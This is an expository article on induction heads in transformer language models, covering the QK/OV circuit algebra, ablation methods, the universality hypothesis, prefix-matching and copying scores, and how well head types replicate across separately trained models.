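# Induction Heads and Attention-Head Types: How Well They Replicate Across Language Models

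## Attention heads and the meaning of replication

An attention head is one of the small parallel units inside a transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Heads move information from earlier words in a text to the current one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have noticed that many heads specialise, and have named the recurring kinds. The best known is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

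A catalogue of head types is more useful if it also describes models that nobody has examined yet. It may not, because training starts from random weights, and two runs with different starting weights end with different weights even when the architecture and training text are identical. Whether head types replicate across models is an empirical question, and a difficult one, because two models can match in one respect and differ in another.

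### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a standard transformer each layer has two parts: a set of attention heads, which carry information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. If x is the vector that enters a layer at some position, the layer computes

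x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

where Attn(x) also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, so a late layer can pick up what a much earlier one left behind. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often handles only 64 or 128, which leaves room for many heads to write to it without interfering.

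After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the unembedding is linear, a token's logit is itself a sum, with one contribution from each head, one from each MLP and one from the original embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain how researchers use this to calculate how much a single head directly raised a particular token. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum, but for any one input researchers can treat it as a fixed factor.)

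### One head, two circuits

At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position so far, including the current one. A large product means a good match. With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q and all the keys into K, the attention weights are

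A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here d is the number of dimensions in a query or key, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. Softmax runs along each row, so each row of A holds one position's weights, which sum to one. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream.

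The four matrices act only in pairs. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to. The product W_V W_O, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends to them. Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why the two circuits can be studied separately. They imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and the OV circuits can be read as tables of which input tokens raise the logits of which output tokens.

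The split can cause errors in real predictions. Suppose one head attends from both "in" and "at" back to an earlier "keep", and then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which token is attending. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind in one-layer models. The split also matters when comparing heads across models, because two heads can have the same attention pattern and write quite different things.

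### Ablation and the two meanings of in-context learning

An attention pattern also doesn't show whether the model depends on the head. The usual test is ablation, in which researchers replace the head's output with something uninformative, run the model again and measure how much worse it does. Ferrando and colleagues list the common replacements: a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the head's average output over many prompts (mean ablation), and its output on another prompt (resample ablation).

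The choice of ablation method can change how important a head appears. Some heads may write nearly the same vector whatever the text, and later layers may rely on that constant. Zeroing such a head pushes the model into states it never reaches in normal use, so the damage overstates what the head contributed. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the part that varies with the input. Ablation can also understate a head's contribution, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing head, which researchers call self-repair. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the head contributed nothing.

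Much of the interest in induction heads comes from their proposed link to in-context learning, a language model's ability to use the text in its context without any change to its weights. The term "in-context learning" has two meanings, which people have confused. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of prompts a model completes correctly when each prompt includes a few worked examples. For instance, a prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with a new country.

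In-context learning can also mean that later tokens in ordinary text are easier to predict because there is more to go on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared a model's average loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th, and called the difference the in-context learning score. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.) *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) renamed this score the token-loss difference, after finding that the heads that most influenced it were not those that most influenced the other measure of in-context learning. The score is relative, so a model with losses of 3.0 and 2.6 at the two positions has the same difference, 0.4, as a better model with losses of 2.5 and 2.1. A claim that induction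 heads "drive in-context learning" in two models is hard to interpret without knowing which measure each experiment used.

### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks learn similar parts predates the work on attention heads. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim they called universality. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, and a circuit is a small set of connected parts. Their examples were units that detect curves and units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse detail, which they had seen in four image networks of different design.

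They called this evidence anecdotal. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs, so a high correlation between units in two networks does not prove that both detect the same thing. They said better evidence would require properly identifying the feature in each network and then showing that the same pattern of weights builds it from the same earlier features.

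Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, came close to that standard by choosing a task small enough to solve completely. They trained small networks to compose the elements of mathematical groups. In the main case, the elements are the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and the network must output the single reordering equivalent to applying two others in succession. The networks consistently learned one general method, which converts each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer off the product. However, several families of matrices work for this method. Which families a network used, how many it used and the order in which it learned them varied with the random seed or other training settings.

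Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways (weak universality), rather than learning the same features and circuits every time they are trained similarly (strong universality). The experiment is unusually clean, but its task has several interchangeable solutions. Nobody knows whether predicting English text allows a comparable range of solutions.

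Later papers have not kept to these definitions. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use strong universality to mean that internal representations converge on a shared canonical form. They judge it less well supported than the weak version, partly because the usual measures of similarity between representations have proved fragile. Yin and Steinhardt treat a shift in the relative importance of two head types as models grow as evidence against "strong versions of universality". That shift concerns what the heads contribute and leaves open whether their circuits match. A result can therefore refute strong universality as one paper defines it without refuting it as another does.

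### Five ways for two models to match

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two models to have the "same" circuit. He proposes comparing components by their function, their position, when they develop in training, their relations to other components, and their location in weight space. For head types in finished models, it helps to use slightly different criteria, namely address, presence, number and depth, algorithm, and causal role.

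Suppose two models, A and B, each have 12 layers of 12 heads and learned from the same text with different seeds. Head 4 of layer 6 is an induction head in model A, but in model B it puts most of its attention on the first token, whatever the text. This mismatch is unsurprising because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Swapping heads 4 and 9 within a layer, along with their weights, would leave every prediction unchanged. Trott points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary in a standard transformer. A fine-tuned copy of model A, however, inherits A's numbering because it starts from A's weights. Studies that compare seeds therefore have to pair heads by behaviour. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) does this by matching heads with the most similar attention patterns.

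Model B also has induction heads, though at different positions from those in Model A. But whether a model counts as having them, and how many, depends on the counting rule. A fixed threshold might find three in A and nine in B. Yin and Steinhardt instead took the top 2 percent of heads in each model, because they needed a representative set to study. With 144 heads per model, that rule selects three in A and three in B. It would also select three in a model with no induction heads, so it cannot show whether a model has them or how many it has.

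Model A has three induction heads, in layers 6 and 7, and model B has nine, in layers 5 to 8. Although the counts differ, the heads are about halfway up in both models. For models of different sizes, the fair comparison is relative depth, which matches layer 6 of 12 with layer 12 of 24.

The algorithm is harder to check, because two different procedures can yield identical attention patterns. In model A, an earlier head tags each token with the token before it, and the induction head searches for a tag that matches the current token. In model B, an earlier head finds where the current token last appeared, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Both induction heads attend to the same position in any repeated text. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built a real example of this problem using the task of deciding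 whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task, some of which sort the list while others look for duplicates, coded each as a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. All 600 models were at least 96 percent accurate, so good performance did not reveal which procedure a model used.

Finally, the heads' causal roles differ. Ablating A's induction heads lowers its few-shot accuracy from 60 to 40 percent, while ablating B's lowers it only from 60 to 58. Other heads in B may perform the same function, or later layers may compensate for the loss. Either way, a finding about the importance of induction heads in A would be wrong for B. So A and B share only the presence of induction heads and their relative depth. A third model could just as well run A's algorithm, with the same effect on few-shot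 accuracy, at a quite different depth.

### Carrying an explanation to a new model

Analysing a circuit takes a lot of work. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports that most direct circuit discovery has involved models of around 8 billion parameters or smaller, and it tries to reduce the work by learning to predict a target model's circuits from those of a source model. Sun and Toneva hope that if a small model and a large one share an algorithm for some task, analysing the small one could be enough to understand both. These shortcuts work only to the extent that the same structures recur across models. Olah and colleagues suggested that if features mostly recur, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them; if not, it would make sense to study a handful of socially important models and hope that they stop changing every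 year. Barez and colleagues add that if only weak universality holds, even a complete account of one model may not generalise to others.

Replication matters more when someone treats a circuit as evidence about the world. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit in that model might seem to explain the disease's mechanism, yet be absent when the same team retrains the model from another seed.

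How closely attention heads must match across models depends on how a researcher uses the finding. Applying an existing test for induction heads to a new model requires only that the model has such heads, and knowing their usual relative depth shortens the search. Applying an existing explanation of how a model completes a repeated phrase requires that the new model use the same algorithm. Switching off heads in a deployed model based on an ablation in a different one requires that the heads play the same causal role in both. A safety monitor that reads a fixed position, such as head 4 of layer 6, may be reading an unrelated head after the next training run.

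## The induction algorithm, read from the weights of small models

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models far simpler than those in everyday use. They trained transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers of attention, usually with 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head. Nearly every step from tokens to logits in such a model is matrix multiplication, so researchers can work out from the weights what makes a head attend to a particular token.

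The one-layer models consisted largely of skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first, such as "keep … in mind". Most heads used these patterns to copy, attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raising their probability. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model did this. A few came close to induction. The tokenizer keeps "Ralph" as one token after a space but may split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attended from "R" back to the whole name and raised the probability of "alph". This works only for pairs that the model learned in training, because the heads don't use what followed "R" earlier in the text.

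In a two-layer model, a later head can also use an earlier head's output through its queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Elhage and colleagues estimated each kind by multiplying the later head's weights by the earlier head's OV matrix and checking whether the product was larger than random matrices would give. Several second-layer heads showed strong K-composition with a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, these second-layer heads often attended to an earlier instance of the token that came next.

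A software bug had distorted the measurement. The corrected measurement still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit is therefore slightly more complicated than the standard account, even in this tiny model.

### The algorithm on five tokens

Given the text A B C D A, an induction head should predict B. Suppose each token has a one-hot embedding, a vector with a 1 in that token's slot and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of two embeddings is then 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

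In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. Its OV circuit copies that token into an unused part of the residual stream. Position 2 now holds its own token, B, and a record that the previous token was A.

In the second layer, the induction head's keys read that record and ignore the position's own token. Its query at the final position comes from the current token, A. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, because the predecessor recorded there is A. If a match is worth 5 points and a non-match 0, softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97:

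| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score from the final A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.007 |

The OV circuit then copies the attended tokens by raising their logits. Suppose full attention to a token would raise its logit by 5. The head adds 0.974 × 5 = 4.87 to the logit of B, 0.07 to A (which occurs twice) and 0.03 each to C and D. If the rest of the model has no preference among the four tokens, the probability of B rises from 0.25 to 0.98.

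Real models need much larger attention scores and logits. The models Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,048. One match with a score of 5 among 2,047 non-matches would get only 7 percent of the attention, and it would need a score of about 11 to get back to 97 percent. Adding 4.87 to one of 50,000 equal logits raises that token's probability to only about 0.3 percent.

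The head also needs a token to attend to when nothing matches. At position 4 in the example, D has not occurred before, so every score is 0. The head would then spread its attention evenly and promote every token so far. The trained heads avoided this by attending to a special token at the start of the text, which the example leaves out. Such tokens have small value vectors, so the head adds almost nothing.

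### The same algorithm as a term in the weights

A second-layer head reads the token embedding plus the outputs of 12 first-layer heads. Both the query and the key come from this sum of 13 parts, so multiplying out the attention score gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One of them performs induction. In the notation of Olsson and colleagues, it is

Id ⊗ h_prev ⊗ W

The symbol ⊗, a tensor product, keeps three operations apart. Id, the identity, means that the information in the query has not moved between positions: it comes from the current token. The factor h_prev is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which has moved the information in the key forward by one position. W is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it gives the score for each pairing of a current token with a predecessor. Written out for current position i and earlier position j, the term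 adds

score(i, j) = Σₖ h_prev[j, k] · W[tᵢ, tₖ]

where tᵢ is the token at position i. If the previous-token head attends only to position j − 1, the sum reduces to W[tᵢ, tⱼ₋₁]. In the five-token example, W is 5 times the identity matrix.

W is itself a product of weights from both heads. If E is the table of token embeddings, with one row per token, then

W = E · W_Q W_Kᵀ · (W_V W_O)ᵀ · Eᵀ

where W_Q and W_K belong to the induction head and W_V and W_O to the previous-token head. (The formula leaves out the division by √d and layer normalisation.) The previous-token head has to write in a form that the induction head's keys can read, and the product W is where that agreement shows up. Neither head's weights would reveal it alone.

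### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

With 50,000 tokens, W has 2.5 billion entries, and so does the table that links each attended token to the logits. To judge whether such a table matches or copies tokens, Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor. In an OV circuit, an eigenvector is a weighted mix of tokens. A positive λ means that attending to the mix raises the logits of the same mix, which is a form of copying. The summary statistic is

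Σλᵢ / Σ|λᵢ|

The score equals 1 when every eigenvalue is positive and −1 when all are negative. For a random matrix it should be near 0, because positive and negative eigenvalues tend to balance. All the induction heads scored close to 1 on both the table for matching (W) and the table for copying (the OV circuit).

Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition and were now testing the K-composition term. They replied that strong composition need not be positive. The bug complicates this defence a little, because the faulty measure was especially sensitive to the kind of composition that induction requires. But it still measured size, which does not change when a matrix's sign is reversed, so the selection cannot have guaranteed positive eigenvalues.

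A head can get a perfect score on this test even when attending to a token lowers that token's own logit. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, an OV table with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it scores 1, but attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying "on average". They also looked at the diagonal of the model's OV table, which shows how each token affects its own logit, and found it mostly positive.

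### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues give the reason in a footnote. An induction head must choose where to attend according to the token before the one it attends to. In the first layer, however, a score depends only on the two tokens being compared and their positions, since no earlier head has moved anything. From the final A, a first-layer head can favour B, or favour position 2, but it cannot favour whatever came after A. (A modified layer whose keys already mix in the preceding token escapes this limit.)

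This argument covers one head. Several heads in a layer could still pool their outputs and leave a later MLP to work out the answer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit on this too. Their task requires the model to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. They showed that a one-layer transformer that always succeeds on sequences of length n must satisfy

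h · m · p = Ω(n)

where h is the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the number of bits of numerical precision. The notation Ω(n) means that the product must grow at least in proportion to n. Three symbols in the alphabet are enough for the result to hold.

The proof turns the transformer into a messaging scheme. Alice holds a string of k bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she may send only one message, it must contain at least k bits, since otherwise two different strings would produce the same message. Alice and Bob then build a sequence together, with Alice's bits in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task must output Bob's bit at the end.

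A head's output is a weighted average, so Alice can compute her own tokens' contribution without knowing Bob's tokens. For each head, she sends Bob the average over her tokens and their total weight, which takes roughly m × p bits, and Bob combines these with his own tokens' contribution to get the head's output. If h × m × p were well below k, Alice would be sending fewer bits than the lower limit allows.

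The theorem allows queries, keys and values to be any functions of a token and its position, and any function may turn the result into an answer. It does assume softmax attention and finite precision, and each key can depend only on its own token and position. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) describes a newer technique that gives one-layer lower bounds for certain tasks even with infinite precision.

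The bound may rule out very little for any particular small model. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, h × m × p is 147,456, far more than a context of 2,048 tokens, so the theorem does not rule out a one-layer solution at that length. Such a solution might pack the whole text into a vector and then look up the answer. The theorem does rule out a one-layer design of fixed size that works at every length. Sanford and colleagues note that with two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, with precision that grows only as the logarithm of n.

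Theoretical papers often use "induction head" to mean the task rather than an attention head that performs it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, defines an induction head as a function from strings to strings. A proof that some network computes this function doesn't show that trained models contain the attention head that Elhage and colleagues described.

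*What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote et al., 2025) proved that two layers with one head each can handle a harder version of the task, in which the model must find every earlier occurrence of the last k tokens and report how often each token came next. Previous constructions needed either three layers or about k heads.

Their first layer gives each position a weighted average of the k tokens before it, with weights that triple at each step back. For k = 2, a position preceded by A and then B stores 0.75 A + 0.25 B, and the reverse order gives 0.75 B + 0.25 A, so the average preserves the order. At the current position, an MLP removes the oldest token from this average and adds the current one, which produces the same kind of summary for the latest k tokens. It can isolate the oldest token because that token always has more than two-thirds of the weight. The second layer compares this summary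 with the averages stored at earlier positions, and the score peaks only where all k tokens match in order.

The construction requires relative position encodings, MLPs, and a version of layer normalisation that rescales each vector to length 1. The embedding dimension must be six times the vocabulary size plus three, far wider than in any practical language model, and the precision must grow with k and with the logarithm of the text's length. The result is approximate and improves as the second layer's attention sharpens. When Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer model on sequences in which each token depended on the previous three, its attention maps resembled those in the construction. Their proof that training finds a solution covers only k = 1, with most of the network's weights set in advance.

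### Other ways to build an induction head

Trained models also match more than one token, by simpler means. Elhage and colleagues saw two-layer models develop an additional first-layer head that attends slightly further back. They presume this head helps create a term comparing the token before the current one with the token two places before the candidate. In the text X A B … Y A C … X A, the basic term gives B and C equal scores. If the additional term adds 3 to a candidate's score when the earlier tokens also match, B gets e³, or about 20, times as much attention as C. Olsson and colleagues often observed heads that make a fuzzy match over several preceding tokens.

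GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, seems to have a different way of performing induction. It adds a position embedding, a vector that identifies each position, to the residual stream at the start. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of heads that use these vectors for "pointer arithmetic". In A B C D A, an earlier head attends from the final A to the first A and copies back its position, 1. The induction head's query turns this into position 2, so the head attends to B. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two mechanisms and explains that the query and key both carry token identities in K-composition and positions in Q-composition.

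The post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports that GPT-2's position embeddings wind around like a spring. On this curve, moving one position forward is nearly the same rotation wherever it starts, so a single fixed matrix can add one to any position.

The two routes can behave differently if the current token has occurred twice before. K-composition gives both successors the full match score, whereas in pointer arithmetic the earlier head splits its attention and copies an average of the two positions, so each successor matches at roughly half strength and more attention goes to other positions. A test in which the token has occurred only once before would not show this difference.

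GPT-2 also uses the standard route. *Talking Heads* (2024) examined K-composition between a previous-token head in the model's fifth layer and an induction head in its sixth. GPT-2's induction heads may therefore not all run the same algorithm. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied could not use the pointer route directly, because they supply position information to queries and keys without adding it to the residual stream. Rotary encoding, which is now common, has the same property. But a deep enough model might reconstruct the missing information. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) builds an induction mechanism without position encoding by using an additional layer to compute each token's position.

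Changing the training task can force the algorithm to change. Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens using text on both sides, so a hidden position has no current token to supply the query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that induction heads in small models of this kind use Q-composition and K-composition together. A first-layer head brings the neighbouring token into both the hidden position and the candidate position, and the induction head compares the two neighbours. Some heads match on the previous token and others on the next. The study also tested copying more strictly than an eigenvalue test does. One head tended to boost the tokens it attended to, but the copied token received the largest boost for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary.

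### What the weights prove, and where MLPs get in the way

Watching a head on sample texts shows only how it behaves on those texts. The term Id ⊗ h_prev ⊗ W is fixed once training ends, so it favours matches even in untested texts, including strings of random tokens. On this basis, Olsson and colleagues argue that researchers can predict how such a head behaves without running the model. But softmax acts on the total of all 169 terms, so finding one term with the right sign doesn't show how much that term contributes to the head's behaviour.

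Adam Scherlis and his team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the induction algorithm in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Induction heads formed reliably in their two-layer attention-only models, with K-composition dominating the QK circuit. The team then replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and compared the result with ablating the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss increase from ablation. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches, or to the first token if there was no match, recovered about 65 percent. Allowing two-token matches recovered another 10 percentage points. The algorithm therefore also appeared in a second group's models, but it left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

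The algebra is harder in larger models. The induction head in GPT-2's sixth layer has 60 heads below it, which gives 61 × 61 = 3,721 terms even without counting paths through more than one earlier head. MLPs are a more basic problem because they apply a nonlinear function to everything in the residual stream at a position. The effect a previous-token head has through an MLP therefore depends on what else is in the stream, and no fixed table W can describe it. A researcher can still compute W for the direct path from the previous-token head to the induction head, but other routes may strengthen or cancel that path's effect.

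Elhage and colleagues report that K-composition with a previous-token head is also the basic building block of induction heads in large models. This is not a full account of the weights, and Olsson and colleagues said in 2022 that they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) reports the same difficulty in a much smaller setting. The study used weights to identify K-composition between the first two layers of its model, but composition through the MLPs made this analysis intractable in later layers, so it relied on interventions there.

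More recent methods do not depend on the head being the right unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split each weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model with MLPs into simple pieces. The pieces were trained so that only a few matter on any given text and the rest can be removed in any combination, even the most damaging one. In the attention layers, these pieces usually spanned several heads, and so did previous-token behaviour. In such a model, h_prev stands for several heads working together, and a search for the single previous-token head behind an induction head would recover only part of the circuit.

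## Where heads attend: tests on random tokens and on ordinary text

Olsson and colleagues could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, so they defined them by behaviour. They gave a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and classed any head that showed both prefix matching and copying as an induction head, regardless of its weights. A head shows prefix matching if it attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. It copies if its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

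Testing on random tokens rules out another explanation for the same attention pattern. In ordinary text, a head might attend from "Mrs" to an earlier "Dursley" because surnames tend to follow titles, and it would do so even if the text had only mentioned "Mr Dursley". Olsson and colleagues note that random sequences exclude heads that just look for plausible next tokens. No token in such a sequence is more plausible than another, so a head can find the right one only from the repetition.

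Random tokens look nothing like the text a model learned from. Penzai's *induction heads 2B*, a tutorial on finding these heads in Google's Gemma model, warns that tokens picked uniformly at random tend to confuse the model. Olsson and colleagues left the most common and least common tokens out of their random sequences.

### Calculating the score

The induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, is the average attention a head pays to the token that followed the previous copy of the current one. Suppose a sequence of n different tokens appears twice. The token at position i in the second copy also occurred at position i − n, so the head should attend to position i − n + 1. The score is

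score = (1/n) Σᵢ A[i, i − n + 1], for i from n + 1 to 2n

where A[i, j] is the attention from position i to position j. On the sequence "cat sun box cat sun box", a head might attend as follows:

| Position | Current token | Token it should attend to | Attention to that token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | cat | sun (position 2) | 0.9 |
| 5 | sun | box (position 3) | 0.8 |
| 6 | box | cat (position 4) | 0.4 |

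The average is 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, or about 0.21 on average. Real tests use longer sequences to lower this baseline. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used 50 random tokens, and at that length evenly spread attention would score only about 0.014.

Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens, repeated them four times, and averaged over ten such examples. With more than two copies, researchers have to decide which earlier copies count. In the fourth copy, each token has appeared three times before, and a head can attend to the token that followed any of those appearances. A head that divides all its attention equally among those three following tokens scores 1 at that position if all three count, but 1/3 if just the latest does.

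To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues converted a head's output directly into logits and compared the increase for the attended token with the increases for all the tokens in the sequence. The score runs from −1, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's. The score ignores how later layers use the head's output, so it can understate copying by a head that acts through those layers.

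Both scores are continuous, so researchers have to choose a cut-off, though Olsson and colleagues describe a clear subset of heads far above chance. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required a head to be in the top 5 percent on both scores. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 1,024 heads, seven heads qualified. The top 5 percent on each score is about 51 heads, so the same cut-off applied to attention alone would have given about 51 induction heads. If the scores were unrelated, two or three heads would be in both groups by chance. The two properties therefore tend to go together, but most of this model's strongest prefix matchers weren't among its strongest copiers.

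### A scan of about 40 models

Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* applies the attention half of the test to about 40 open models, including small ones that Nanda trained for interpretability research, some without MLPs. It runs each model on a sequence of repeated random tokens and shows the model's heads as a grid of cells coloured by induction score. The mosaic quickly shows where strong prefix matching occurs in a model, but it has no copying score. If other models resemble Llama, some of the high-scoring heads would fail the full definition.

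Tom Lieberum applied both criteria in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He found likely induction heads in the open model families GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. He also gave the models a passage from *Harry Potter* with its first paragraph repeated. In the largest GPT-2 model, at virtually every token in the repeated paragraph, one of these heads attended to the token that had come next the first time. The passage was in ordinary English, but ordinary text rarely repeats a whole paragraph.

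### One name for two definitions

Elhage and colleagues had defined induction heads at the level of weights, as part of a two-head circuit in which the induction head reads the output of a previous-token head. The behavioural definition doesn't require that circuit. Models of all sizes contain induction heads in the behavioural sense, but people who use the term sometimes miss the difference and can mistakenly conclude that the circuit is understood in all of those models.

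In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could check that the definitions agreed. For each head, they combined the tables W for all earlier heads, giving more weight to heads that attended strongly to the previous token, and summed the eigenvalues of the result. This sum correlated well with the prefix-matching score, and the eigenvalues of the OV circuit correlated well with the copying score. They had no such check for models with MLPs. Scherlis's replication showed that the simple circuit is incomplete even in small models.

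A weak induction score may not reflect a learned induction circuit. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that prefix-matching scores were lower than usual, but did not disappear, in a model whose training did not optimise it for copying from context. The researchers also took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which already had previous-token heads, and fed it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although those heads were untrained. Some of them later became strong prefix matchers in the trained model. Scores of 0.7 or more are far above this level, but a cut-off of 0.1 would include heads whose attention comes more from chance than from training.

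High scores on both tests show that the head can locate and promote the next token of a sequence that is new to the model, so it is a good candidate for further study. The scores do not establish which algorithm the head uses or whether the model would do worse without it.

Scores on repeated random tokens may not show what a head usually does. Random tokens have no grammar, topic or meaning, so a head that relies on these in ordinary text can use only the repetition. It might perform induction in the test but do something more complex elsewhere. A head that doesn't switch to induction would score low, even if it depended heavily on context in ordinary text. The problem is small if most high-scoring heads also mainly perform induction in ordinary text, but checking this requires evidence from text that isn't random.

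### Matches that are not exact

Olsson and colleagues gave some of the first evidence themselves. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, they found three heads that passed both random-token tests but behaved differently on other text:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

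On *Harry Potter*, the literal copying head predicted repeated names, phrases and finally whole sentences. The translation head was shown the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model read one version, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning would come next. Its attention jumped back and forth instead of moving along one word at a time, because word order differs between the languages. The head did not always directly make the right word more likely. Olsson and colleagues guess that this is because later layers process its output further. That would also fit its low copying score.

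For the third head, they wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the line combined a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From each colon, the head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. With four categories in random order, even attention would put only about a quarter there. The head often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. (The paper's table puts this head in layer 8 and the text in layer 26.)

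The pattern-matching head has the highest prefix-matching score of the three and the literal copying head the lowest, so the score can't identify which heads copy literally. Olsson and colleagues suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation, much as copying English could be seen as translating English into English. Alternatively, the head may copy tokens when it reads embeddings directly and match meanings when it reads the output of earlier layers. They picked these three heads from a model with 1,600, so the examples show that such heads exist but don't show how common they are.

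Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied how inexact matching works in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. HeadVis is a tool for browsing a head's attention over a large sample of text. Its induction score is calculated from ordinary text, at the places where literal induction would apply. One head they found this way showed standard induction, attending from "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". But it attended most strongly from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared earlier in the text.

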